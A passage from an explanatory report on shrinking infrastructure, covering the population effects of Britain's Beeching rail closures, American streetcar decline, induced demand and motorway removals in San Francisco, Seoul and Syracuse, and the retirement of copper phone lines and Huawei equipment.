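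The researchers combined census records from 1901 to 2001 for about 13,350 parishes with a digital map of the lines and stations open in each decade. They gave each parish an index of rail access, which is higher when a resident can reach the nearest stations quickly by road and many other stations quickly by train. They held travel speeds at 1950s levels, so that the index changed only when lines or stations closed. Then they ranked parishes by how their populations had changed before 1951 and compared each one with its neighbour in the ranking, so that a parish that lost more rail access could be compared with one that had been growing at a similar rate but lost less.

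A 10 percent loss of rail access between 1951 and 1981 reduced a parish's population by about 3 percent, relative to a parish that lost none. Over those years, population grew by about 25 percent in the fifth of parishes with the smallest cuts and hardly changed in the fifth with the largest. The gap had not closed by 2001. The average effect was the same after controlling for the new motorways, but it was much smaller in parishes that gained good motorway access.

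Places with deeper cuts also ended up with a smaller share of educated men and more people of retirement age. The later journal version, *The spatial impacts of a massive rail disinvestment program* (Gibbons, Heblich and Pinchbeck, 2024), adds that the cuts reduced local jobs.

One of the team's own checks is a reason for some caution about the size of the effect. They looked at 474 stations that Beeching had listed but that were still open in 1980. Nearby parishes also lost population, by between a quarter and a little over half as much as parishes whose stations closed, depending on the measure. This might be because some of those lines had lost trains even though they kept their stations, or because the matching missed some of the decline that was coming anyway. Two other methods, which predict closures from the shape of the network, gave larger but less precise estimates than the main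 one. The direction of the effect looks secure, and 3 percent is a reasonable middle figure.

These figures show people moving from one place to another, so they do not measure a national loss. Gibbons and colleagues offer only a rough calculation of that loss. Average rail access fell by about 40 percent, and earlier research suggests that productivity falls by at most 0.05 percent for each 1 percent of lost access. Together these imply a productivity loss of up to 2 percent, or about 1.8 percent after allowing for the benefits of people moving to larger cities. In 1963 that would have been over £500 million a year, several times what the closures saved. But the calculation counts only access by rail, and by the 1960s most travel went by road, so the true loss was probably far smaller.

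### Reopening the lines

A closed railway line is easy to restore for a few years, but this becomes harder as people put its land to other uses. British Rail, formerly British Railways, sold land it no longer needed. Buyers turned the old routes into housing, roads and farmland, and engineers removed many of the bridges. The line between Bedford and Cambridge closed although Beeching had not recommended it, and a radio observatory's telescopes now stand on part of the route. The government's plan to reconnect Bedford and Cambridge needs a largely new route.

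The largest restoration so far is the Borders Railway, which opened in September 2015 from Edinburgh to Tweedbank, along part of a route that had closed in 1969. The 30 miles of new railway cost about £294 million, and the measurable benefits in the official business case were below the cost. Passengers made about 1.3 million journeys in the first year. Stations at the southern end had far more passengers than forecast, and several nearer Edinburgh had fewer.

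The Northumberland Line, from Newcastle to Ashington, lost its passenger trains in 1964 but kept its track for freight. It reopened to passengers in December 2024 at a cost of about £298 million, against an earlier estimate of £166 million. Reopening was expensive even though the track remained, because the line still needed six stations and new signals. The line to Okehampton in Devon, where quarry trains had kept the track in use, reopened in 2021 for about £40 million.

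Okehampton was the first success of a national fund, Restoring Your Railway. Railway-News' *Reverse Beeching* reports that the fund launched in 2020 with £500 million for studies, business cases and the reopening of local lines. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, cancelled it in July 2024 to save money, and the government has since approved a few projects separately. One is the line from Bristol to Portishead. Buttle recounts that the railway cancelled the line's evening, midday and Sunday trains before closing it to passengers in 1964.

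It is uncertain how far reopening a line reverses the effects of closing it. What Works Growth's *Rapid evidence review*, which assesses 29 studies of rail investment, accepts that losing a station reduced population but warns that new lines may not have the opposite effect. Some of the studies find more jobs near new stations and others find no increase, and the gains can come at the expense of places a few kilometres away. Gibbons and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in the past. Parishes that gained a station in the 1830s grew by about 30 percentage points more than others over the following decades, while parishes that lost their nearest station after 1951 lost roughly half as much, and most towns that a railway had helped to create survived its closure.

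### How American streetcars disappeared

On 31 March 1963, four days after Beeching published his plan, the last of Los Angeles's old streetcars stopped running. By then almost every American city had lost the electric streetcars that had carried most of its passengers around 1920. Only a few, including Boston, Philadelphia, San Francisco and New Orleans, kept some of their lines. Sovacool and colleagues list the streetcars as a case of decline by substitution, in which another system replaces the old one.

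Streetcar companies were in trouble before most Americans had cars. Their contracts with cities, called franchises, commonly fixed the fare at five cents. Prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so a company that spent four cents on each ride before the war would have spent about eight afterwards and lost three cents on every passenger. Many cities eventually allowed higher fares, but by 1919 so many companies were insolvent that President Wilson appointed a commission to investigate.

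Franchises also usually required a company to pave the street between its rails and for a foot or two on either side. This made sense when horses pulled the cars and wore out the surface, but electric streetcar companies still had to do it, and so helped pay for the roads that motorists used.

The number of registered cars in the United States rose from about 8 million in 1920 to 23 million in 1930. Cars took passengers from the streetcars and blocked their tracks, which slowed the service and drove more passengers away. When the rails wore out, a company could replace them and repave the street, or it could buy buses, which ran on roads already built at public expense, and leave the paving to the city.

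Many people blame a conspiracy for the loss of America's streetcars. National City Lines, a bus company founded in 1936, bought transit systems in about 45 cities and replaced many of their streetcars with buses. Its investors included General Motors, the tyre maker Firestone and two oil companies. In 1949 a federal jury convicted the companies of conspiring to monopolise the sale of buses and supplies to the systems National City Lines controlled, but acquitted them of conspiring to take over the transit industry. The judge fined General Motors $5,000. In 1974 Bradford Snell, a lawyer on the staff of a Senate subcommittee, accused General Motors of destroying the streetcars to sell more vehicles.

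Blaming National City Lines for the decline of American streetcars does not fit the dates well. Americans took nearly 14 billion streetcar trips in 1920 and about 6 billion in 1940, and most of that fall came before the company had bought many streetcar systems. Cities where it did not own the streetcars lost them too. Detroit's city government ran its own and gave them up in 1956, Chicago's public authority did the same in 1958, and Washington's stopped running in 1962 after Congress ordered a change to buses.

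The Second World War was close to an experiment in restricting car use. Streetcar trips rose to more than 9 billion in 1945, while the government rationed petrol and tyres, but fell below 4 billion by 1950, when cars were on sale again. National City Lines probably hastened the end of streetcars in the cities where it bought systems, and it removed any chance of modernising them. But cars and public roads explain far more of the national decline, and fixed fares and paving duties left the companies too weak to resist it.

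Some cities have since built new tramways, usually called light rail. San Diego opened one in 1981. In 1990 Los Angeles opened a line to Long Beach that cost nearly $900 million and largely follows the route of an electric railway closed in 1961. The old railway's land made this possible, as in the Scottish Borders, but the city had to buy almost everything else again.

### Dismantled or displaced

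Workers took up the rails in both countries. In Britain, a single owner chose to do this after an official appraisal favoured removal, as on the Klamath. In America, hundreds of companies and cities made the decision separately over about forty years, with no overall plan.

Road travel had already displaced Britain's closed railways and America's streetcars before the tracks were removed. British planners could close a third of the network because so few people still used it, and American companies could switch to buses because cities had already paved the streets. Illich's objection that people merely exchange one dependence for another holds here, since people travelled more each decade and relied more on cars. Giving up rail had become easy for most people, but it remained hard for those who could not drive and for places that the new motorways did not reach. These people and places had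 little influence over either decision.

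## Urban motorways: when removing a road does not move the traffic

Britain closed railways that most travellers had already left. Urban motorways are a harder test of whether a system can shrink, because those that cities have removed often still carried tens of thousands of vehicles a day. Their removal usually did not jam the surrounding streets, although officials had expected it to. The reasons also help explain why road networks seem to need endless expansion.

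### Why new lanes fill up

Governments usually justify a bigger road by the time it will save. Suppose a motorway carries 100,000 vehicles a day, a congested trip along it takes 20 minutes, and planners calculate that extra lanes would cut the trip to 18. If traffic stays the same, drivers save about 3,300 hours a day, worth about $24 million a year at $20 an hour.

But a quicker trip attracts more drivers. Some people who used to travel early, take the train or shop nearby now use the motorway, and each extra vehicle slows the others. Transport researchers call this induced demand. It resembles the rebound effect, with road space in place of fuel. If traffic grows in the same proportion as the lanes, each lane is as crowded as before, the trip takes 20 minutes again, and planners can make the same case for widening the road again.

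*The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) is the best-known test. It uses official counts of traffic and lanes on interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003 to estimate the elasticity, the percentage by which traffic grows when the length of the lanes grows by one percent.

Cities with more roads have more traffic, but that could be because governments build roads where they expect traffic. Duranton and Turner therefore estimated the elasticity of traffic with respect to roads in three ways. Comparing cities of similar population and geography gave 0.86, and comparing ten-year changes within cities gave 1.00. For the third estimate, they predicted each city's highways from a 1947 highway plan, an 1898 railway map and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Highway builders often followed these old routes, but no railway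 company in 1898 could have anticipated how much people would drive a century later. A link between the predicted highways and traffic should therefore reflect the effect of roads on traffic. This method gave 1.03, their preferred estimate.

Suppose a city has 1,000 kilometres of interstate lanes, which carry 12 million vehicle-kilometres a day, an average of 12,000 vehicles per lane. If it adds 100 kilometres of lanes, an elasticity of 1.03 implies that traffic rises by 10.3 percent, to 13.24 million vehicle-kilometres. Each lane then carries an average of 12,033 vehicles a day, slightly more than before.

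| Source of the extra traffic | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Lorries and other commercial driving | 19–29% |
| More driving by existing residents | 9–39% |
| People moving to the city | 5–21% |
| Drivers switching from other roads | 0–10% |

The four sources account for the whole increase only if each is at the top of its range. If each is at the bottom, they account for a third of it, so the total increase is better established than its causes.

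New lanes also explain only a small part of the long-run growth in driving. Between 1983 and 2003, interstate lanes in the average metropolitan area grew by 12 percent, while traffic on them more than doubled. With an elasticity of about one, the new lanes account for roughly 12 percentage points of that growth. The rest must have come from other changes, such as a growing population.

Earlier studies, mostly of Californian counties or whole states, had found elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, which would give drivers some lasting relief. Later studies of Japanese expressways and European cities found values of one or more, though in Europe the effect was weaker where drivers paid tolls. Duranton and Turner also found that extra buses did not reduce traffic, apparently because other drivers filled the space that bus passengers had left. They concluded that charging for road use was the main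 remaining way to reduce congestion.

A new road still has value when the elasticity is one, because more people and goods travel on it, but it does not provide the time saving that usually justifies building it. Duranton and Turner add in a footnote that this elasticity implies a nearly flat demand for travel, so there are always more people willing to drive at about the present cost. If so, the new drivers gain little beyond what the trip costs them in time and money.

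### What happens when a road closes

In 1997 London Transport and the British government commissioned a study of how reducing road capacity affects traffic. Local councils had been rejecting bus lanes and pedestrian streets for fear that displaced cars would clog neighbouring roads. *Disappearing traffic* (Cairns, Atkins and Goodwin, 2002) presents the original findings and a follow-up, covering more than 70 cases in 11 countries, including pedestrianised city centres, bus lanes, bridge repairs and roads destroyed by earthquakes.

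The researchers counted vehicles on the altered road and the roads around it before and after the change, then divided the difference in the total by the altered road's original traffic. Tower Bridge in London carried 44,242 vehicles before it closed for a month in 1993. The neighbouring crossings gained only 8,737, and the other 35,505, or 80 percent, disappeared from the area. When a bridge in Munich closed in 1988, all of its 32,000 vehicles reappeared on other roads.

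Traffic fell in 51 of the results and rose in 11. The mean change was a fall of 21.9 percent and the median a fall of 10.6 percent. The median is the better guide because a few extreme cases exaggerate the average fall. In Nuremberg, for example, traffic fell by an amount equal to 146.6 percent of the traffic on the closed streets, because the city was also discouraging driving in other ways.

Surveys of drivers suggest that after a road closes, people change their route or the time they leave if other roads have room. If not, some take a bus, combine errands, share a car, shop elsewhere or stay at home. Number-plate surveys found that up to half the cars on a busy commuter road may differ from one day to the next, so a closure affects many people whose habits are not fixed. Travelwest's *Impact of highway traffic capacity reductions* adds that traffic falls only as much as it has to, so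 a town that was badly congested before a closure will probably remain so.

The sample has several weaknesses:

- **Selection.** Councils tend to carry out only their better-planned schemes, as Cairns and colleagues acknowledge, so the average may not apply to a badly planned one.
- **Repeated cases.** The 62 results are not 62 separate closures. Several schemes appear more than once, at different dates, and a single closure of the A13 road in 1996 supplies three results from three Saturdays in June.
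- **Boundaries.** A driver who makes a long detour outside the counting area seems to have disappeared.
- **Time.** Some falls did not last. A car-sharing lane in Leeds showed a fall of 10.6 percent after one month and a rise of 25.5 percent after 13 months. In Cambridge the fall appeared only over four years.

An earlier version of the research found a median fall of 14 percent, so the estimate has come down as the sample has grown. TransportXtra notes that not everyone accepts the findings, and that those who disagree have tended to ignore rather than disprove them.

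The two studies agree only roughly. If closing lanes cut traffic as much as building them adds it, nearly all the traffic on a closed road would eventually disappear, not a tenth of it. Duranton and Turner did find an elasticity of 0.82 where interstate lanes had shrunk by more than 5 percent, but they suspect that most of those reductions were temporary closures. Their figure also covers only interstates, so drivers who moved to ordinary streets would count as lost traffic. Timing probably matters too, since most of the British counts cover months, and people take years to change their jobs and homes.

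### How a fixed forecast inflates the cost

The assumption that traffic is fixed exaggerates both the gain from widening a road and the loss from removing one. In an invented example, a short motorway carries 80,000 vehicles a day through a city, and the parallel streets carry 150,000 and have a capacity of 160,000. A common engineering formula gives the time for a trip as *t* × (1 + 0.15 × (*v*/*c*)^4), where *t* is the time on an empty road, *v* is the traffic and *c* is the capacity. A trip that would take 10 minutes on empty streets now takes 11.2, and the same trip takes 8 minutes on the motorway. The table shows what happens in this example if the city removes the motorway.

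| Motorway traffic that disappears | Vehicles a day on the streets | Minutes per trip | Yearly cost to travellers at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 230,000 | 16.4 | $178 million |
| 11% (close to the median) | 221,200 | 15.5 | $148 million |
| 22% (close to the mean) | 212,400 | 14.7 | $122 million |
| 50% | 190,000 | 13.0 | $70 million |

The cost includes a loss for people who stop driving. They could have kept driving in the slower traffic but chose not to, so they lose less than the extra time the trip would have taken. The table is based on the assumption that they lose half that time on average.

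Delay rises steeply once streets are over capacity, so in the second row the cost falls by 17 percent even though only 4 percent of all vehicles disappear. Whether this changes the decision depends on what the motorway costs to keep. If repairs, noise and the land under it cost $130 million a year more than a street-level boulevard would, the city should keep the motorway in the first two rows and remove it in the last two. Correcting the forecast therefore matters most when the decision is close, which is usually when the structure needs expensive repairs.

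### San Francisco

An earthquake damaged San Francisco's Embarcadero Freeway on 17 October 1989. The double-decked road ran along the waterfront and took drivers from the Bay Bridge to Chinatown and North Beach. It was meant to reach the Golden Gate Bridge, but residents stopped the extension in the 1960s. The city's legislators voted to remove freeways in 1970, 1980 and 1985 but did not win the regional and state support they needed.

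The state transport department, Caltrans, considered strengthening the freeway, rebuilding it below ground level or replacing it with a street. The Congress for the New Urbanism (CNU), which campaigns for freeway removal, says Caltrans intended to rebuild and warned of chronic congestion otherwise. Mayor Art Agnos wanted a boulevard and a streetcar line. Cervero, Kang and Shively (2008) report in *From Elevated Freeways to Surface Boulevards* that public opinion moved towards removal as people realised it would cost far less than strengthening the old structure. By the time demolition began in March 1991, the city had also managed without the freeway for more than a year.

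The predicted traffic jams did not happen. Drivers used the street grid to the south and other ramps to the bridge, while the city retimed traffic signals, changed lane markings and expanded public transport. The boulevard opened in June 2000.

Better traffic figures exist for the Central Freeway, another damaged road in the city, which had carried more than 80,000 vehicles a day. When Caltrans closed its middle section in August 1996, an official predicted 45-mile queues, and state planners warned that morning commutes could lengthen by up to two hours. Neither happened, which the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported had baffled planners. Six weeks later, researchers found 42 percent of the closed section's traffic on the three main detours. Increases on other routes equalled more than half of the closed section's traffic.

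Most of the traffic had moved to other roads. In a survey of drivers who had used the freeway, 66 percent had switched to another freeway, 11 percent used only city streets, 2.2 percent had switched to public transport and 2.8 percent no longer made the trip. About a fifth said they made fewer trips. San Francisco officials had underestimated the spare capacity on other roads more than they had underestimated people's willingness to stop driving. The publicity may also have frightened drivers away in the first weeks.

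Commuting by public transport from the Embarcadero area rose by 75 percent in the 1990s, but the number of homes there rose by 54 percent, so trips per home rose by only about 14 percent. Jobs in the area grew by 23 percent between 1990 and 2005, compared with 5.5 percent in nearby neighbourhoods. Removing the ramps gave developers much well-placed land to build on, and Cervero and colleagues think this may have mattered as much as the change of road.

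Their estimates of house prices are harder to interpret. After allowing for the size, age and location of each home, they found that homes within two miles of the Embarcadero sold for about $118,000 less before the demolition. But the model also shows a fall of about $300,000 after the boulevard opened, which they suspect reflects the end of the dot-com boom. For homes within three quarters of a mile, a separate gain of about $284,000 almost cancels that fall. They conclude that the boulevard raised values slightly, but their estimates vary too much with the housing market to be a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

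Chinatown, whose merchants had fought to keep the freeway, lost a third of its jobs between 1990 and 2005. Cervero and colleagues attribute the decline partly to newer Chinese-American shopping districts, and note that most tourists did not come by car. But those districts had better road access, so the merchants may have been partly right to oppose the removal. In Hayes Valley, beside the Central Freeway, the number of Black residents fell by 36 percent in the 1990s while the number of white residents rose by 33 percent. The city reserved half the new housing on the old freeway land for people on low incomes. Rebuilding the road is now unlikely because it would mean demolishing those homes.

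### Seoul

The Cheonggyecheon expressway in central Seoul dated from around 1970 and ran above a road that covered a stream. The road and expressway together carried about 168,000 vehicles a day, according to Development Asia's *Revitalizing a City by Reviving a Stream*. Gases from the sewer below had corroded the expressway, and from 1997 the city allowed only small cars on it. In 2000 engineers judged it unsound and estimated that repairs would cost $95 million.

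Lee Myung-bak made removing the expressway and reopening the stream the centre of his 2002 campaign for mayor of Seoul. Cervero and colleagues put the cost of the project at $313 million, more than three times the estimate for repairs. Unlike San Francisco, Seoul chose the more expensive option, but it also gained a park several kilometres long. Demolition began in 2003 and the stream opened in 2005. Pumps supply most of its water from the Han River, so the stream also has running costs.

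Bocconi University's *Cheonggyecheon Stream* reports that, because of the project, traffic in the city centre was 7 percent lower in 2007 and bus use rose by 15 percent. But the city had also reorganised its whole bus network in 2004, with new routes, fares and bus lanes. Landscape Performance Series gives the 15 percent as an increase for all of Seoul between 2003 and 2008, which removing one road could hardly have caused. The removal shows that a very busy corridor can close without lasting gridlock if the city expands public transport at the same time, but not how much traffic would have disappeared without the bus reforms.

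Land within 50 metres of the stream rose in price by 30 to 50 percent, about double the rate elsewhere in the city. Office rents nearby rose by 20 percent, according to Lee Kuan Yew World City Prize's *Seoul*. These gains went to property owners, while many of the small traders along the road were tenants or had only a street stall. The city moved hundreds of stallholders to a disused stadium and later moved them again when it demolished the stadium. Landscape Performance Series also reports that the number of businesses in the area grew twice as fast as in the rest of the city centre, but that figure is for 2002–2003, before the stream opened, so it cannot measure the park's effect on trade.

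Seoul had removed overpasses before Cheonggyecheon. Seoul Solution's *Removal of Overpasses in Seoul to Improve the Cityscape & Transportation Environment* lists those the city took down from 1994 onwards, often because they were deteriorating or stood in the way of a subway line or a bus lane.

### Syracuse

In Syracuse, New York, crews began taking down an elevated section of Interstate 81 in November 2026 (Willis, 2026, *Another milestone*). The road opened in stages between 1959 and 1969. It cut through the 15th Ward, home to nearly 90 percent of the city's Black residents, and displaced more than 1,300 families (Jefferson, 2026, *State Shuts I-81 Ramp*). The viaduct was ageing and no longer met modern standards. A new one would have been wider and required demolishing more buildings, so in 2019 the state chose to replace the old one with street-level roads.

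New York State prepared another route before it began removing the Interstate 81 viaduct in Syracuse. High-speed junctions opened in June on Interstate 481, the bypass east of the city (Pace, 2026, *New I-81 interchanges open; first phase of viaduct project complete*). Federal officials agreed in September to rename the bypass Interstate 81. On 16 November the state closed the first ramp for demolition. It had carried about 10,000 vehicles a day, mostly local commuters. The rest of the 1.4-mile viaduct should come down in 2027 and 2028, according to WSYR's *Progress on I-81 Project in Syracuse* (2026). Until then nobody can measure how much of the corridor's traffic, about 100,000 vehicles a day, will disappear.

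The project's estimated cost rose from $2 billion to $2.25 billion (WRVO, 2022) and has since passed that figure because of inflation and design changes (Abbott, 2026, *The Interstate 81 project was estimated to cost $2.25 billion*). The first phase involved more than $1 billion of contracts (CNY Signal, 2026), and the main contract for the second is worth $2.1 billion. Only part of this money pays for removal, since the second contract also covers rebuilding a stretch of another motorway, Interstate 690, and renewing 25 local streets with their sewers and water pipes (Thorpe, 2026, *NYSDOT Awards Its Highest-Ever Roadbuilding Contract for I-81 Viaduct*).

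Most of the money comes from the state's capital plan. A federal programme created in 2022 to repair the damage that highways had done to neighbourhoods awarded another $180 million, with $150 million going to the state and $30 million to the city. In July 2025 Congress cancelled the money that the programme had not yet committed. The state kept its share, but Syracuse lost its $30 million, which was for pavements, street lights, trees and cycle lanes. The city has not replaced the money, although its auditor has asked Congress to do so. The loss is about 1 percent of the project's cost and will not stop the demolition, but the money was for the part of the plan meant to benefit the people who live beside the road.

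### Short links in a growing network

The removed roads were short and had alternatives nearby. San Francisco had a dense street grid and other freeways, Seoul had a large subway, and Syracuse had a motorway bypass, which the state has improved to carry through traffic. Seoul and San Francisco shrank their motorway networks slightly, whereas Syracuse is mainly replacing one route with another.

National networks have meanwhile kept growing. The United States has nearly 49,000 miles of interstate highway, of which the Syracuse viaduct is 1.4 miles. Interstate lanes in American metropolitan areas grew by about 6 percent in each of the two decades that Duranton and Turner studied, a period that includes the demolition of the Embarcadero Freeway.

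Closing lanes is much easier to reverse than demolishing a road, so a city can use a closure to test a forecast before it commits to demolition. In 1999, engineers removed a tenth of the capacity of Vauxhall Cross, a major junction in south London, under a plan that let them restore it within three hours. A newspaper predicted doomsday for drivers, but the change caused few problems. Such trials work best where drivers have other routes. None of the cases that Cairns and colleagues collected involved permanently closing a long motorway between cities, so their median gives little idea of how much of its traffic would disappear.

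## Telephone networks: retiring copper lines and removing Huawei equipment

Cities removed short stretches of motorway while the rest of the road network grew. Telephone companies are retiring whole national networks, the copper wires that connected most homes and businesses in rich countries. They chose to do this because the old networks were no longer profitable. Over the same years, governments made mobile operators remove working equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, which the operators would rather have kept. BT, Britain's former telephone monopoly, is doing both.

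### What the copper line did besides calls

A traditional telephone needs no mains plug because it gets its power through the phone line from the exchange, the local building where the lines meet. Exchanges have backup power, so copper phones usually keep working in a power cut, as The Independent's *BT delays new digital network switchover timetable* explains.

Other devices came to rely on the same line. Nearly two million people in Britain, many of them elderly or disabled, have a personal alarm (telecare). When the wearer presses a button, a pendant sends a radio signal to a box plugged into the telephone socket. The box dials a monitoring centre and opens a loudspeaker so that staff can talk to the wearer. *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines* (Jackson, 2026) lists lift telephones, fire alarms, payment terminals, door entry systems and industrial sensors among the other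 equipment still on copper. Some large organisations have lines that nobody documented.

With a digital landline, the phone plugs into a broadband router, which turns speech into data. The router stops in a power cut unless it has a battery, and some older alarms cannot send their signals reliably over the new connection. The telephone company may not know a customer has an alarm, because councils or private firms usually supply alarms.

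### Why the owners want to close it

Operators that have built fibre or cable networks alongside copper have to maintain two systems for customers who need only one. The French operator Orange gave maintenance costs and electricity use among its reasons for closing its copper network, where active lines fell by 30 percent between 2017 and 2021 (Orange, 2022). In Britain, manufacturers no longer make spare parts for the analogue network, and engineers repair it with parts taken from closed sections. The UK government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies* reports more than 2,600 major incidents on the network in 2024/25.

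A telephone company makes most of the saving from closing an exchange only when the last customers leave. Suppose an exchange costs £100,000 a year to run and serves 1,000 lines. If 990 customers leave, the company saves very little, because it still has to power, repair and secure the building. If it can move the last ten, it saves the whole £100,000. The cost per remaining user rises, as it did on the heating network, but here the owner wants everyone to leave. It could spend thousands of pounds on each of the last ten customers and still gain, and it has a strong motive to hurry them.

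### Britain's first deadline

BT announced in November 2017 that it would retire the analogue network by the end of 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New measures to better protect vulnerable customers agreed with Telecoms firms* describes the change as the industry's decision and says that nobody will have to lose their landline because of it.

Virgin Media, which runs a separate network, had already broken part of that promise. Between August 2022 and December 2023 it failed to record properly which customers had telecare alarms. It also disconnected customers it knew had alarms when they did not respond to its messages. Ofcom (2025) found that this put thousands of vulnerable people at direct risk of harm, because their alarms could not reach a monitoring centre while the line was off. It fined the company £23.8 million, reduced from £34 million because Virgin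 Media admitted its failings.

Two Virgin Media customers died in 2023 after their pendants stopped working, according to Comms Business' *Details emerge on incidents that halted digital switchover*. One died in June, six to eight days after the failure, and the other in November, four to six days after. Both had underlying health conditions, and nobody has formally linked either death to the device. Virgin Media said it had no reason to believe the disconnections played any role. The government said it did not know whether the failures had contributed.

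The deaths changed the programme even without proof of a link. In December 2023 providers signed a charter and stopped moving people who had not agreed to it. They committed not to move any telecare user until the provider, the customer or the alarm company had confirmed that the user had a working alarm. BT then postponed the closure to the end of January 2027. The BBC's *BT scraps digital landline switch deadline* quotes the head of Silver Voices, a campaign group for older people, who called the extra year "a token concession".

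### The last million lines

Openreach, the BT subsidiary that runs the lines, still had about 2.5 million to move in April 2026 and a little over 1 million at the end of October, about 300,000 of which served businesses. The number fell by about 53,000 a week. At that pace, nearly 400,000 lines would remain on 31 January 2027, and the pace may well slow because the customers who were easy to move have already moved. Virgin Media had moved 95 percent of its landline customers by early December and expects to finish at some point in 2027, according to ISPreview's *Virgin Media O2 report 95 percent of UK users now switched* (2026).

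Openreach has used prices to push the remaining providers off the old lines. ISPreview's *Openreach Pilot Emergency UK Phone Lines for 2027 Analogue Switch-Off* (2026) reports that Openreach's charges for these lines were due to double by October. Telecompaper's *BT says over 95% of customers have migrated to digital landlines* describes a trial in which BT tried to get the attention of a small group of customers who had ignored letters, emails, calls and texts for two years. It paused their broadband but kept their landlines running.

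Openreach will move homes that miss the deadline to a temporary service called Emergency Voice Access, which costs providers £35 a month per line before tax and retail margin. ISPreview's *EE UK to launch new Limited Landline Services* (2026) reports that BT's sister brand EE plans to put phone-only customers on its version from 1 February 2027, at a higher price and without voicemail. Under the April plan, the emergency service left out broadband and could not carry alarm or lift signals, but Openreach has since agreed to keep broadband running where it can. Business lines will not have the same protection, according to ISPreview's *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off* (2026), so a forgotten lift telephone could stop working.

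Switching the remaining customers is expensive partly because companies have to deal with them individually. Virgin Media had to contact 42,991 telecare customers again after its failures, and it has sent engineers to knock on thousands of doors. It also gives customers without a mobile phone a backup line with an eight-hour battery. Ofcom found in February 2026 that BT staff could wrongly record whether a customer had an alarm, and that repairs for telecare users could be slow. According to ISPreview's *Ofcom secure BT changes to protect vulnerable UK users* (2026), BT agreed to add system alerts, extra checks and better training.

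Providers can still cut off a customer who never responds. The UK government's *Communication Providers Final Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires at least three attempts to reach the customer and then 30 days' notice, or 60 for anyone the provider knows to be vulnerable. For telecare users, the provider must also warn the alarm company or local council, if it knows which one is responsible. The protocol allows for "exceptionally rare" cases in which no alternative service exists, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of December 2023.

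All of these safeguards depend on knowing who has an alarm, and the councils that hold many of the records are behind in upgrading to digital alarms. The Local Government Association's *Digital switchover* survey found that 16 of 63 councils that provide telecare had fully digital alarms, and 13 had upgraded fewer than half or none.

### How France closes copper by area

Britain is switching off the telephone system that runs over copper, but many homes will keep a copper wire for broadband. France is closing the copper lines themselves, ending both telephone and internet service over them. The plan set out by ANCT, the state agency for regional development, closes them in seven batches of communes (municipalities).

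| Batch | Planned closing date | Premises in the batch | Share of all premises closed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2025 | 210,000 | 0.6% |
| 2 | January 2026 | 954,000 | 3% |
| 3 | January 2027 | 2.3 million | 8% |
| 4 | November 2027 | 7 million | 25% |
| 5 | November 2028 | 10.5 million | 50% |
| 6 | November 2029 | 10.5 million | 75% |
| 7 | November 2030 | 10.5 million | 100% |

The regulator's rules, described in Arcep's *La fermeture du cuivre au 31 janvier 2026* (2026), require Orange, which owns the network, to announce closures at least 36 months ahead and to show that fibre is available throughout the commune, with limited exceptions. Companies then stop selling copper subscriptions, and Orange switches off the lines at least 12 months later. Orange had to postpone the end of sales by a year in a quarter of the communes due to reach that stage in January 2026.

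The rule also gives companies laying fibre a reason to finish, since closing copper brings them customers. France had an advantage because more than 95 percent of premises could get fibre by September 2026, and fibre already accounted for 85 percent of internet subscriptions, according to Arcep's *Marché du haut et du très haut débit fixe*.

France's fibre rule protects places, so a household does not have to be on a list of vulnerable customers to benefit, whereas Britain's method relies on identifying those customers. But the rule does not ensure that old alarms work over fibre, and in September 2025, 28 percent of customers on copper broadband did not know that the network was closing. Orange may also close copper in buildings whose managers refused fibre, if another fast service, such as fixed 4G or 5G, is available. The French batches have been small so far, and Arcep's president warned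 that closures from January 2027 would affect many more customers. That month, 2,161 communes are due to lose their copper service (Pujol, 2026, *Plus de 2 000 communes vont perdre l'ADSL d'ici quelques jours*).

### American rules

The United States has no national closing date for copper lines. Companies ask permission to end old services area by area, under rules partly shaped by an early failure. In October 2012 Hurricane Sandy wrecked the copper lines on part of Fire Island, a strip of beach communities off Long Island. Verizon offered residents a wireless box instead, which handled ordinary calls but not fax machines, medical alarms or shops' card terminals. After many complaints, Verizon agreed in 2013 to lay fibre.

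In 2016 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a test for companies that want quick approval to end traditional phone service. The replacement must perform about as well, reach emergency services and work with important devices that people attach to the line. The FCC has been loosening these requirements since 2025 to speed up closures.

Many states also require one company to serve anyone in its area who asks, as the "carrier of last resort". In June 2024 California's regulator refused AT&T's request to be released from this duty, because AT&T had not shown that another company would serve the customers it wanted to give up. AT&T may still replace its copper lines as long as it keeps providing telephone service. This is the most direct of the three countries' protections, since the company has to offer service even where it loses money.

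### Britain's order to remove Huawei

Operators considered Huawei's mobile equipment good and cheap, and BT had bought from the company since 2005. By 2020 a large share of Britain's masts used Huawei equipment. In January 2020 the government barred Huawei from the core of 5G networks, the central part that directs traffic, and capped its share of the outer part, mainly masts, at 35 percent. In May the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips that depend on American technology. British security officials concluded that they could not vouch for Huawei equipment built with substitute chips.

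In July 2020 the government told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove it from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this order and the January decision together to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The benefit was greater security against spying and sabotage. Ministers put no price on this, so the order did not depend on showing that removal would pay for itself.

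BT estimated its own cost at about £500 million. Days before the announcement, its chief technology officer, Howard Watson, told MPs that removing Huawei equipment within three years would cause blackouts for customers across the country, and he asked for at least five years and preferably seven. He later told the BBC that the need to switch people off copper was growing by the day. Both warnings may have been sincere, but an owner has reason to stress the risks that support its own plans for keeping or removing equipment.

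The cost depends heavily on the length of the deadline. Suppose an operator has 1,000 masts, the equipment on each costs £50,000 and lasts ten years, and the ages are evenly spread. If the operator must replace all of it within three years, the equipment on 300 masts will wear out in that time anyway. The equipment on the other 700 is replaced an average of three and a half years early, which wastes about £12 million. With a seven-year deadline, the equipment on only 300 masts is replaced early, by an average of a year and a half, and the waste is about £2 million. Operators also faced a cost that this invented example leaves out. They replaced Huawei's 4G equipment too, although the ban covered only 5G, because new 5G equipment generally had to work with 4G equipment from the same supplier.

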